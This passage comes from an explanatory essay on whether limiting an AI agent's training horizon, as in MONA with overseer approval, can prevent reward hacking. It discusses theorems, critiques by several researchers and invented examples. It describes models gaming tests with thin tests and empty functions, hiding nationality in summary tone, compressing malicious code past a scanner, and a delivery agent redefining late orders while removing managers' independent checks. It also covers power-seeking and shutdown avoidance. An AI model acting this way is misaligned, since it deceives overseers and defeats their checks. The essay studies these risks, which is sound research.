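The obvious signs of damage didn't appear. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company could safely check less. He and colleagues read it cautiously, because these measures don't capture security incidents or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Reviewers who look at one change at a time are poorly placed to notice that slow decay, because it affects the codebase as a whole.

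The final change in the Bun port added about a million lines, so it was never realistic for people to review every piece. At 500 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read it once. Sumner read much of the code himself, but he also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When he found a recurring fault, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

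Training would need far more judgments than this, because an agent attempts each task many times and MONA requires a reward for every step. A model would have to oversee most pieces, with people checking a sample of its verdicts. Dividing long work would then make it possible to oversee only if that model is hard to fool, and the step judges for mathematics give reason to doubt that it would be.

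### What makes a job divisible

In all the successes so far, the work was divided before the model began. A novel has sections, a written solution has lines, the rules of the Towers of Hanoi define a move, and Bun already consisted of 1,448 files. The research agents had to plan their own work, and they planned it badly. Ought's suggestion that a system can treat dividing the work as one more subtask is therefore the least supported part of the claim.

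In a port, reviewers can also check each piece against the original. A Rust file is correct if it behaves like the Zig file it replaces. An experiment has no such reference, because whether it was worth running depends on the question, the other experiments and what the field already knows. A judge therefore has to see most of the project to assess a small part of it.

The order of the work matters less in porting a codebase than in research. If a model translates file 700 badly, file 701 is still the right file to translate next. In research, one result usually decides what to try next, so a wrong conclusion on the first day can lead to a week of well-run experiments on a question that no longer matters. An overseer who checks only whether each experiment was run well would approve all of them.

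Mistakes in a port are also fairly easy to find and repair late. A failing test points to a fault, and someone can usually fix it without redoing the other files. But no test fails when a research agent abandons a good hypothesis. The only sign is a dull paper at the end, and it takes an expert to trace that back to a decision made in the first ten hours.

Finally, Sumner could easily check the whole port with an independent test suite that predated it. He reports that no test was skipped or deleted, so the models couldn't write thin tests and then pass them, as the agent in the opening example did. For a research paper, the nearest equivalent is review by people who have spent months on the same question, and Kirgis and colleagues could arrange that for only two papers.

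Most long jobs probably mix the two kinds of work. Sumner himself decided to rewrite everything at once and to translate mechanically without redesigning, and he could not have learned from file-by-file review whether those decisions were right. The research agents did the divisible work of searching, coding and running experiments well. A short horizon is only a small disadvantage for such work, because an overseer can reward it piece by piece. For a decision such as dropping a hypothesis, the overseer would have to approve or reject it based on its expected later value, and there is much less evidence that piecewise training can teach such decisions.

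## Can an overseer's foresight replace rewards that arrive after the horizon?

In principle it can. If an overseer knew exactly how much reward would follow from each step, training with a horizon of 1 could match the best that ordinary RL achieves, and no task would need a longer horizon. Real overseers know less, and an agent won't learn good moves that its overseer fails to recognise. An overseer may also foresee a high reward without noticing that a hack produces it, and then the hack horizon falls to one step as well.

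### Two theorems about approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how well MONA can perform. Both use the value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, which is the expected total reward from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ to the end of the task.

According to Theorem C.3, perfect approval gives an optimal policy. Suppose the overseer's approval of an action equals the value of the state it leads to, assuming that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ takes over from there. MONA then chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

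$$r^{I}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\, V_{\pi^*}(s') \,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This sum is what the action earns now plus the most that can follow it. An agent that picks the largest sum in every state acts optimally, by a standard result called the Bellman optimality condition.

The theorem assumes that training finds the best action in every state and that the approval is exact. An overseer who can score every available action correctly has largely solved the task already. Farquhar and colleagues call the result an existence proof. It shows that a horizon of 1 doesn't by itself limit what an agent can achieve.

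"Optimal" again means optimal for the reward as written. In the earlier example with three plans, ideal approval for the first step would be 10 for the useful plan, 6 for the shortcut and 20 for the setup hack. Adding the first step's own reward gives 9, 6 and 19, so an agent with a horizon of 1 would alter the records. Perfect foresight about a flawed reward cuts the hack horizon from 30 to 1 and leaves no workable window. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in Camera Dropbox by computing approval from the hidden score, which a real developer wouldn't have.

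Theorem C.4 assumes less. The approval is now the value of the next state if some expert takes over, and the expert doesn't have to be optimal. The theorem guarantees that from every state the agent earns at least as much as the expert would. The expert's own action is always one of the options, so the agent's first action followed by the expert's play can't be worse than the expert's play alone. The same argument then applies at the next state, and so on to the end of the task:

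$$V_\pi(s_1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + V_\pi(s_2) \,\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + V_\pi(s_3) \,\right] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; V_{\text{MONA}}(s_1)$$

Here $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards for the agent's actions. Each inequality replaces one more of the expert's actions with one of the agent's.

An invented task with two choices shows how far this gets. All the reward arrives after the second choice:

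| First choice | Reward if the expert makes the second choice | Reward from the best second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 20 |

Suppose the overseer always starts with B, out of habit, and earns 5. Its approval for A is 6, the highest of the three, so the agent starts with A, makes the best second choice and earns 8. The agent earns more than the overseer but misses the 20 available through C, because the overseer values C by what the overseer itself would do next.

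A developer could run the process again with the trained agent in place of the expert, and C would then get an approval of 20. Repeating this until nothing changes is called policy iteration, and it ends at the optimal policy for the written reward. If the 20 came from a hack, the agent would learn the hack in the second round.

C.4 also requires the overseer to know exactly how much reward the expert would earn from each state, which is different from knowing the expert's opinion of the state. When approval in the gridworld was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. C.4's guarantee, like C.3's, covers only the reward as written.

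### Move 37 and what an overseer can recognise

Choice C in the table resembles move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to find. They also use the move to show why someone might accept that limitation. The move turned out to be good because the reward in Go is exactly right, since winning is the goal of the game. When the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a hack, and Farquhar and colleagues don't think we can count on people to tell which.

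Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that move 37 is a good example of what MONA would miss. When Lee returned to the board and saw AlphaGo's move, he thought hard about it rather than dismissing it as a mistake. Commentators called it unusual and then seemed to follow the idea. Filan thinks a 5-dan amateur, who is much weaker than a professional, wouldn't have valued the move highly, though a top professional of March 2016 might have. Lindner added that the overseer could be a team of experts who debate the move.

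This reply helps MONA less than it seems to. Training favours the action with the highest score, so the overseer would have had to prefer move 37 to the moves that strong players usually make, not just take it seriously. By Filan's own account, the commentators didn't think it was a blunder but didn't see why it had to be the best move.

Filan had better examples of moves that approval would miss. Go programs have overturned a good deal of human opening theory, and some of their opening moves look bad until about ten more moves have been played, in a game that typically lasts about 200. If he is right that looking ahead ten moves is often enough to judge such a move, a horizon of about ten, with approval for the resulting position, could recover many of the moves that one-step training would lose. That is a good argument for a middle horizon. We can't learn from Go whether such a horizon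 would also prevent reward hacking, because the game's reward has no flaw to exploit.

He also proposed an experiment in which a Go program that plays at about the level of a 5-dan amateur estimates the value of each position, and those estimates serve as the approval for training another program. By Theorem C.4, the trained program should do at least as well as the amateur against a fixed opponent, provided the estimates are accurate. The experiment would measure how much better it does, which the theorem doesn't determine. Lindner liked the idea and said that open-source versions of AlphaGo make it feasible, but didn't think Google DeepMind should spend heavily on it. It was still a proposal when they spoke in 2025.

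Lindner expects the agent to surpass its overseer by a large margin, because judging ideas is easier than inventing them. When he advises students, he often sees research proposals that he would never have come up with but thinks someone should definitely pursue. An agent trained on his approval could therefore become much better at research than he is, and he would expect more from an agent trained on the approval of better researchers. He doesn't claim it would match ordinary RL with a correct reward, but he thinks it could still be well above human level and good enough for jobs such as automating AI safety research.

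The argument goes beyond Theorem C.4. In the table, the overseer gives C a low approval because they consider only their own follow-up. If the proposal spelled out the follow-up, an overseer who read it could approve C immediately. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why an action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but they warn that explanations make single-step reward hacking more likely. The agent then has a reason to write whatever will persuade the overseer.

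A research proposal is also unusually easy to judge, because its author wrote it for someone who hasn't done the work. Most steps in a project have no such document. The NeurIPS experiment with research agents showed that the decisions that ruin a project can each look sensible on their own.

### What the overseer can't see from outside the project

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the drawbacks in most detail in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. He considers a system that thinks privately for any length of time, without access to the outside world, and then proposes one action. From time to time, a human auditor stops the process and scores the proposal before anyone carries it out. That score is the only training signal, and it affects only the thinking since the previous proposal. Byrnes later added a note that the idea is now also called MONA.

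He agrees that this solves the narrow problem it is meant to solve, because training can't accidentally reinforce a harmful action for its good results if results never enter the score. But he objects that such an agent wouldn't care about anything that happens later. He compares it to an employee who believes, every time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press Send and that their boss will then judge them on that email alone. Even a lazy or dishonest employee cares a little about next week's meeting, but this one doesn't, so all the concern for whether the project succeeds has to come from the boss.

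An overseer whose foresight replaces later rewards has to know a great deal. An agent designing an aeroplane might propose to email the bolt supplier and ask about the tempering temperature of the steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the overseer can only know that by understanding the design so far and some metallurgy. The overseer has to pick this email out from thousands that look just as reasonable but would achieve nothing. Byrnes expects that in the limit the overseer would have to redo much of the project.

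Gathering information is even harder to reward. In another of his examples, an agent working on laser sensors for cars says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser intensity and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the agent is really unsure, and the agent has no incentive to be honest about it. So training teaches the agent to ask for information that seems useful to the auditor, which can be quite different from the information it lacks.

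Byrnes adds that the agent won't act for reasons its auditor can't follow, and he too cites move 37. He thinks these limits together could keep such a system from ever doing anything significant. But he bases this on his expectation that powerful AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and he says it might not hold for language models. He also worries that his complaints have good answers he didn't look hard enough for.

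One answer is that a language model starts out imitating people who cared whether their projects succeeded, so most of its proposals will already be sensible, and the auditor can choose among a few good options instead of thousands of useless ones. The loan experiment fits this, since the model wrote useful summaries even though training never rewarded them. Another answer is that the auditor can take their time. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that scoring in training could use prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects, even if these take far longer than the agent did. The auditor would then be better informed, but few developers would want to pay for that at every step. Lindner thinks producing approval probably costs more than MONA saves in computation.

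A somewhat longer horizon would also help with the laser standard. Suppose the agent buys the standard, reads it and writes a specification, which an automatic check scores three steps after the purchase. At a horizon of 4, that score counts towards the purchase. If the agent already knew what the standard contains, buying it doesn't improve the score, so training gives the purchase no extra credit, and nobody has to find out what the agent knew. This works only if the information improves a score within the horizon and the check is sound.

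### Foreseeing the reward but not the hack

Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) argues that approval also fails to prevent reward hacking. In his example, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer scores each paragraph by imagining the rest of the book. The AI is heading towards a book that contains pro-AI propaganda. The overseer imagines reading it and either is persuaded by the propaganda or notices only that the book would sell. Either way, the first paragraph gets a high score, so training reinforces a multi-step plan even though the training horizon is one step.

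Ngo thinks this is hard to avoid in any system worth building. To train a capable agent on long tasks, the overseer has to predict the consequences of its actions in detail. An overseer whose predictions are too vague to reproduce the propaganda is also too vague to know which bolts a rocket will need in several months' time. He backs this with a formula. Let $M(s,a)$ be any approval an overseer might give, and define a reward

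$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Each step's reward $R$ is its approval $M$ minus the discounted best approval available at the next step. If the agent takes the best action at every later step, each subtracted term cancels with the next step's approval, and the total discounted reward equals the first step's approval. One-step training on $M$ and ordinary RL on $R$ therefore favour the same actions. A horizon of 1 doesn't rule out any behaviour by itself, so all the protection has to come from what the overseer approves.

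That conclusion seems right, but the formula shows only that approval could encode any hack, not that the approval people actually give will do so. Nobody would write $R$ down as a reward in practice, because it contains the overseer's judgement of every possible step. A real reward is something like the number of books sold. An overseer who watches an agent alter its records can object at that step, whereas a final score would only show that the evaluation went well. The formula also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own feedback.

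Lindner replied to Ngo's novel that a policy that exploits the overseer's imagination could be optimal under MONA, but that training is unlikely to produce one. The novel begins with a model that already plans to deceive. A model without such a plan would have to stumble on the setup for a hack, and the overseer would have to prefer that setup to the honest alternative. Lindner expects most setups to look odd to a person.

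Filan replied with a story that needs no plan. An AI makes chemicals for an overseer to assess, and one of them happens to be mildly toxic in a way that makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees giving a thumbs up in that state, and so gives a thumbs up now. Training then nudges the AI towards stronger versions. Filan admits the story is unrealistic, but from it he worked out which overseers are at risk:

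| What the overseer foresees | Effect on the hack |
|---|---|
| neither the high reward nor the hack | approval gives no credit to the setup |
| the high reward and the hack behind it | the overseer disapproves |
| the high reward but not the hack behind it | approval reinforces the setup |

An ignorant overseer is safe under MONA because they have no reason to reward steps toward a hack they don't know about. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent told to make money that starts sending malicious code past a scanner. Under ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who has never worried about compression has no reason to prefer compressed code, so under MONA the agent gets no reward for compressing it.

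The overseer in the last row gives the setup hack exactly the approval that is ideal under Theorem C.3. Lindner agreed that this overseer would fail, but he thinks the other two cases are much more common. Such an overseer would have to predict results very well without noticing how they come about, and he couldn't think of many convincing examples. He did accept a prediction market as one. If some traders spot the hack and bet on a high reward, the price rises, but an overseer who reads the price doesn't learn why it rose.

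In Filan's other example, which seems more worrying than Lindner acknowledged, an agent hands part of its work to something else that pursues a target, such as a program, a company or another person. The overseer can be confident that the target will be met without knowing how. Filan pointed out that a rule against this would be hard to apply, since even asking a friend for help would count. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves because the target is the right one in effect gives the outcome reward early. He said designers have to avoid this, but he had no general method for doing so.

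Delegation of this kind is already routine. On the Bun port, some copies of Claude were instructed to make the program compile and tried to do so by putting in empty functions. An overseer asked to approve that instruction in advance would probably have said yes, and would have correctly predicted that the compile errors would disappear. Overseers of long projects are in the last row of the table whenever they approve a goal without knowing how it will be reached, which is likely to happen fairly often.

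### When approval comes from results

Farquhar and colleagues tested an overseer that looks at results instead of predicting them. In the loan task, the model's first step is to summarise an application. They gave each summary to a copy of a decision-maker that training no longer changed, let it accept or reject the applicant, and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The model still learned from one step at a time. Because the decision-maker was frozen, the model also couldn't develop a private code shared between its summaries and its later decisions.

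The hack still came back quickly. The model learned to put the applicant's nationality into the tone of the summary, and the frozen decision-maker reacted to the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too. Such a signal can be subtle, as in two summaries by an agent trained with ordinary RL, both about an applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described this as a very low ratio of debt to income when she was listed as Welsh, but as a narrow margin that needed careful consideration when she was listed as English.

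The test-writing example shows that an agent can be rewarded for writing thin tests even when the rest of the task is done honestly. Suppose an honest programmer always takes over after the agent has written its tests. An honest program that passes 60% of thorough tests will probably pass a larger share of thin ones, so approval based on the programmer's score favours thin tests. The formula in Theorem C.4 would give the same approval, because it uses the reward an expert would actually earn. Like the step scores built from later results, this kind of approval effectively lengthens the horizon.

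So the source of the approval matters as much as the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, running roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Approval comes from | Main consequence |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts finishing the task personally after this action | Very safe, but the agent can't go beyond plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The agent can use plans that the overseer understands but couldn't have made |
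| A stronger predictor, such as a market or a research team | Allows more strategies, but the predictor may price in a hack without reporting it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the score | Blocks hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, but the agent can steer the overseer into one |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary RL, except that hacks relying on details missing from the simulator earn nothing |
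| The agent finishes the task for real | The same as ordinary RL |

They used the overseer's prediction of an action's usefulness in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. Using this prediction fits Lindner's point about research proposals, since the overseer only has to recognise a good plan. The frozen decision-maker is an example of the overseer finishing the task, except that the frozen model takes the overseer's place.

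The ordering is supported mostly by argument. The loan experiment tested two points on the list, and Farquhar and colleagues left the rest to future work. Heath has begun that work, but only with small runs in the gridworld. The prediction market's place on the list is especially uncertain. Well-informed traders could foresee nearly every reward, including those from hacks, and if the overseer simply copied the market price, its approval would be much like the reward in ordinary RL. But if the traders had to explain their bets, the overseer could discover the hacks by reading the explanations.

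## Do good long-range plans and exploits have the same structure?

An overseer can reject the setup for a hack only if it looks different from the early steps of good work. A limit on the training horizon can exclude the hack only if the hack's reward comes later than the reward for the work. People who think the two horizons can't be separated doubt that either condition holds. A good long-range plan gives up some reward now for more later, and so does a hack that needs setup. Both are easier with money, trust, information and influence over how other people judge the results. If these people are right, training that can teach an agent to plan this way can also teach it to set up hacks.

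The argument doesn't cover shortcut hacks, which involve no waiting and make up most of the hacks that researchers have measured so far.

### One reporting system, built for two reasons

Suppose a wholesaler puts an AI agent in charge of deliveries and rewards it each month for its reported results, mainly the share of orders that arrive on time. Two versions of the agent both decide to build a reporting system, one to find out where orders get stuck and the other to make its own figures look good.

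| What the agent does | Use for running the business | Use for improving its own figures |
|---|---|---|
| Gets access to sales, stock and finance records | Shows where orders get stuck | Shows which figures affect its rating |
| Spends three months building the system | Takes time away from deliveries | The same |
| Reports accurately for the rest of the year | Managers can act on the reports | Managers learn to trust the reports |
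| Persuades managers to drop their own spreadsheets | Saves duplicate work | Removes the only independent check |
| Sets the definition of a late order | Later than the date first promised | Later than the latest revised date |

The two versions act identically until the last row. If 200 of 1,000 orders miss the date first promised, but 150 of those meet a revised date, the on-time rate is 80% measured against the first date and 95% measured against the revised one. To get the same rise honestly, the agent would have to speed up 150 orders enough to meet the first date.

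Some made-up rewards illustrate the effect on the workable window. The agent loses 3 points a month for the three months it spends building the system, then earns 2 points a month for accurate reports. Until month 13, the managers' spreadsheets would expose a changed definition, so changing it gains nothing. From month 13, changing it earns 5 points a month instead of 2. Counting from month 1, the honest plan first beats doing nothing at a horizon of 8 months, where it totals 1 point. The hack first beats the honest plan at 13 months, with 14 points against 11. So horizons of 8 to 12 months seem to produce the work without the hack.

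But by month 13 the agent has built up trust for honest reasons, and changing the definition now earns 5 immediately instead of 2, so a horizon of 1 is enough to favour it. Any horizon long enough to get the system built also brings the agent to a point where the hack is one step away. Camera Dropbox had a milder version of this problem because its job and hack shared their first two moves.

A hack is easier to exclude with a horizon limit if its setup has no honest use. If an agent has to falsify records months before an evaluation, doing its job well brings it no closer to the hack's reward. A horizon limit can therefore exclude more setup hacks when less of their setup would happen anyway in the course of good work.

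### Does skill at long tasks come with persistence?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made a general argument for shared structure in his 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviorist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Nobody would normally say a blender wants to blend apples, but the word would start to fit if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

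Soares argues that the real world constantly disrupts plans, and that a system that drifts to a new target after each setback won't reach a distant goal. Skill at long tasks is therefore largely the ability to get around obstacles and return to the target. He adds that the target need not be the one the system was trained for. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. A system with this skill and the wrong target would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

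In the wholesaler's case, the finance department might refuse access to its records. An agent that is good at long projects would find another way to get the figures, perhaps by reconstructing them from invoices. The employer would welcome this if the agent were trying to speed up deliveries, but the agent would use the same skill to improve its own rating.

Steven Byrnes reviewed the post and agreed that the unconventional solutions people praise in an AI and the reward hacking they complain about often come from the same ability. He still voted against including the post in a collection of the best posts of 2023, because he found it obvious and thought it ignored known ways around the problem. One is to build a system that also wants to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goals. Another is not to build systems that pursue long-range goals on their own. A third is to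 train on judged steps, which could produce a system whose goals don't lead it to turn on its overseers. He considers this third approach sound in principle but doubtful in practice.

Paul Christiano objected to the word "wanting". A system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X may not want X, since it will work on Y instead if asked. If the prompt sets the target, people can change the target, but arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do that. Another reader commented under the post that a chess program plans very well but does nothing if its opponent flips the board.

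Other readers quoted Soares's earlier answer that the world is too complicated for anyone to write out a long plan in advance. A biologist's plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, so the reasoner has to keep running as the results come in. One reader replied that you could ask the model for the best next action each time something happens, which is close to what MONA does in training. Another objected that even if the model alone had no troubling goal, the model combined with a program that keeps asking it for the next step might behave exactly like something that has one.

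One commenter asked for predictions and gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that raters preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. They also expected AI to manage such long tasks without general goal-directedness. Someone pointed out in reply that nobody had said how to measure whether a system is still a mere tool, which was the point in dispute.

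Soares's argument makes it likely that good plans and exploits require the same skills. But the argument is about what finished systems can do, and an agent's ability to plan is distinct from its optimization horizon. Two plans can require the same skills and still earn their rewards at different times.

### How much weight the future gets

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of the claim that different goals call for the same early moves. They measure power, the ability to achieve many different goals, by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose every place on a map gives a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place then averages 1/2 per step, while one that can settle in the better of two places averages 2/3.

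Their main example is a small map where the agent can go left or right. The right side contains a copy of the left side plus one more place to stay. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching places gives one that makes right better. So at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour right as favour left, and the extra place adds more that favour right.

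With a discount factor of 0, the agent considers only the next place, so neither direction has an advantage if rewards are random. At every discount factor between 0 and 1, going right has an advantage. In this example, therefore, no discount factor above 0 is low enough to be harmless.

The broadest results are for a discount factor of 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. In many environments, the best policy for most reward functions then avoids any one state that the agent can't leave, including being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with discount factors close to 1 will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

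A lower discount factor makes slow accumulation less attractive. Suppose an agent can settle where it is for an average reward of 1/2, or spend $k$ unrewarded steps reaching a choice of two places, the better of which gives 2/3 on average. Waiting is better on average only if $\gamma^k \times 2/3$ is greater than $1/2$. This requires γ above 0.75 for a one-step delay and above about 0.97 for a ten-step delay. But the threshold is the same whether the agent wants more options for honest work or for an exploit.

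The theorems describe optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. They give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although designers try to pick good rewards. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power. They also construct a case where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

A related result suggests that the discount factor by itself reveals little about incentives. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a version of it, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates it. For any reward function and discount factor, a designer can construct a second reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different discount factor. One way is to set

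$$R'(s) = V(s) - \gamma' \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\, V(s') \,\right]$$

where $V(s)$ is the most the agent can expect from state $s$ under the old reward and discount factor, and $\gamma'$ is the new discount factor.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 6 now, or build trust for no reward now and receive 10 at the next step. At a discount factor of 0.9, building trust is worth 9, so the agent builds it. At 0.1, building trust is worth 1, so the agent takes the 6. The new reward function gives 8 for building trust and still gives 10 at the next step, so at 0.1 building trust is worth 8 + 1 = 9, and the agent builds it again. In effect, the designer has given the agent most of the later reward in advance.

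Managers do something similar when they reward a salesperson for winning a client's confidence before any sale. Rewards like these give a short-horizon agent the incentives of a long-horizon one. Ngo's objection to approval, discussed earlier, relies on nearly the same algebra.

### Arguments that length does divide them

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that AI's advantage lies mostly in work with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program to a specification. A company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal in their sense, because nobody can confidently assess it until the company has carried it out. They expect AI to have a "sweet spot" at horizons that aren't too long, and extra intelligence to help less and less beyond it.

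Their main reason is that the future gets harder to predict the further ahead it is. Complex weather models beat simple rules for days or weeks, but then their advantage fades. Barak and Edelman also cite entrance tests for the Swedish army. Men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85. The chief executives earned three times as much. These figures show whom companies choose, and Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies paying so much would choose badly.

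They also argue that long horizons are hard to learn from. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts reach a reward at the end. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings, but this is out of date now that developers use it to train language-model agents.

If Barak and Edelman are right, most valuable work has a fairly short work horizon, so limiting the training horizon would sacrifice little of it. They write less about hack horizons, but one of their examples is relevant. A programming agent that writes the tests for its own future code could write a faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and collect high rewards on later tasks. They thought this worry was unfounded if training maximizes the reward for each task separately. The test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues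 later supported this view, at least for episodes of two steps.

Unpredictability might discourage exploits less than it discourages useful work, though. An agent that improves deliveries depends on drivers, customers and competitors, while one that redefines lateness can predict the next report almost exactly. Over a long horizon, the exploit could become the safer choice.

Their "short-term" also refers only loosely to time. Designing a bridge to stand for decades counts as short-term because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Winning a chess game counts too, even if it takes sacrifices. In both cases, someone can evaluate the result on its own merits. One reader objected that science often lacks this property. Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would work until Grigori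 Perelman turned it into a proof.

### An agent that can't use the outside world

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that would gain nothing from power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back replies and rewards. The episode ends when the operator leaves. The agent maximizes only the current episode's reward, and it can't affect the outside world until it has received that reward. Taking over the world therefore wouldn't increase its reward, even if it knew how to do it.

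In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the agent learns from them. The agent asks for the mentor less often as it has less left to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers, which in practice would mean simulating the entire world. They concede that nobody could run the algorithm as it stands, but hope its design features will carry over to practical systems.

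The protection comes from the sealed room as much as from the short horizon. An episode could last a minute or a week, as long as nothing outside can affect the reward before the door opens. An agent with internet access and one-hour episodes could be much less confined. Inside the room, the agent can still manipulate the operator, who might give a high reward for a flattering or misleading message. Cohen and colleagues include the operator to score work that a program can't, such as a research agenda, and don't count the operator as a safety measure.

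The wholesaler's agent couldn't do its job inside such a room. It could propose a reporting system, but the operator would have to judge the proposal before seeing whether it worked, so the reward would be a form of approval.

In 2024, Cohen and four co-authors argued in the journal *Science* for legal limits on building highly capable agents that plan over long periods, partly because an agent able to recognise a safety test could behave well until the test was over. Given the result about discount factors, inspectors enforcing a law based on training horizons would also need to know what the early rewards were for. They would need access to the horizon itself, which OpenAI didn't publish for the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A company could also get around such a law by training a model on short tasks, then connecting it to software that repeatedly prompts it for the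 next step of a ten-year plan.

### Does useful work need long-term goals?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Joe Carlsmith asks whether useful systems need long-term goals. He focuses mainly on safety research done by AI, and thinks much of it doesn't require such goals. A system can write papers under supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs and test security without caring about what happens after the task.

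In harder cases, people need plans they couldn't make themselves. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI suggests a plan and then next steps as circumstances change, but it cares only about the reward for its current suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to invent them, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest steps that really do lead to the money. The AI can therefore plan a year ahead without caring about anything beyond its next reward.

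An agent like this would gain nothing from the managers' trust in month 13. It would suggest redefining late orders only if someone would approve of that today. Carlsmith adds that if the agent fools its supervisor, the likely result is a plan that looks good and doesn't work, rather than a plan to take control. That failure is much less dangerous, though it could still be expensive.

He accepts several reasons for doubt. People may be unable to check the plans that matter most. Developers may be unable to control whether a system ends up with only short-term goals, and someone could fairly easily turn a capable short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. Systems trained directly on long horizons may also perform better. He thinks developers may well train for long-term goals even where they don't need to, because customers want things like a year's profit.

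Even developers who train systems on short horizons want them to take the distant future into account. For example, a company may train a chatbot on single conversations and still want it to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for ten years.

### Can the overseer see why each step helps?

Perhaps good plans and exploits differ in whether an overseer can understand them. Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser explains how each decision improves something the company can measure. For example, selling a product at a loss to gain market share is a long-range investment, but the adviser can explain it in one sentence. The chief executive's strategy has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of possible replies can justify, so the company has to follow it blindly.

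In the wholesaler's case, an explanation isn't enough. Each of the first four steps has a true and sensible explanation whichever version of the agent is running, and the last step has a plausible one, since the customer may have agreed to the revised date. To object in time, an overseer would have to notice what else a step makes possible. The best time to object would be when the agent suggests dropping the spreadsheets, and a careful manager might keep one.

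The two plans differ in a way unrelated to their length. Accurate reports are still worth having after the managers learn everything about how the agent produced them, but the changed definition stops earning reward once they find out about it. This difference is a good test only if the overseer can find out how the agent gets its reward. An overseer who foresees the reward but not the hack behind it would approve both plans, which is the case where Filan identified approval as weak.

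More steps can help the overseer catch a hack, but only if the steps look odd. Suppose the overseer has a 10% chance of noticing each step that has no honest purpose. A hack with twelve such steps is then noticed about 72% of the time, and a hack with one such step 10% of the time. The reporting system takes a year to set up but contains only one such step, so Lindner's expectation that most setups look odd is little help here.

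An overseer's mistakes may also be consistently biased. In Camera Dropbox, random errors in the approval did less harm than Lindner had expected, and he called them fairly benign. He was more worried about consistent biases, though he hopes people will correct theirs when an agent shows them a better choice. A manager who likes to see figures improve has such a bias and favours the changed definition every time.

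This mostly replaces separation by horizon with separation by understanding, but the horizon still affects how much the overseer's understanding counts. In month 13, the changed definition brings 3 more points a month than the honest one. At a horizon of 1, a mild objection is enough to prevent the change, because the overseer only has to mark it down by more than 3 points. At a horizon of 8, the shortest that would get the system built without approval, the overseer has to mark it down by more than 24 points, and so has to be either nearly certain that the change is bad or very harsh.

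Lindner similarly advises making each step as long as safety allows. A developer might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. He would choose the step length partly by analyzing what a model could do in that time and partly by testing how well the overseers judge work of different lengths. Better tools for overseers would allow longer steps.

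## Does training on short tasks produce agents that can do long ones?

If a model trained on hour-long jobs can go on to do week-long ones, developers don't need to reward outcomes a week away. The work horizon of a week-long job would then be much shorter than the job, and a short limit on the training horizon would make the model only slightly less useful.

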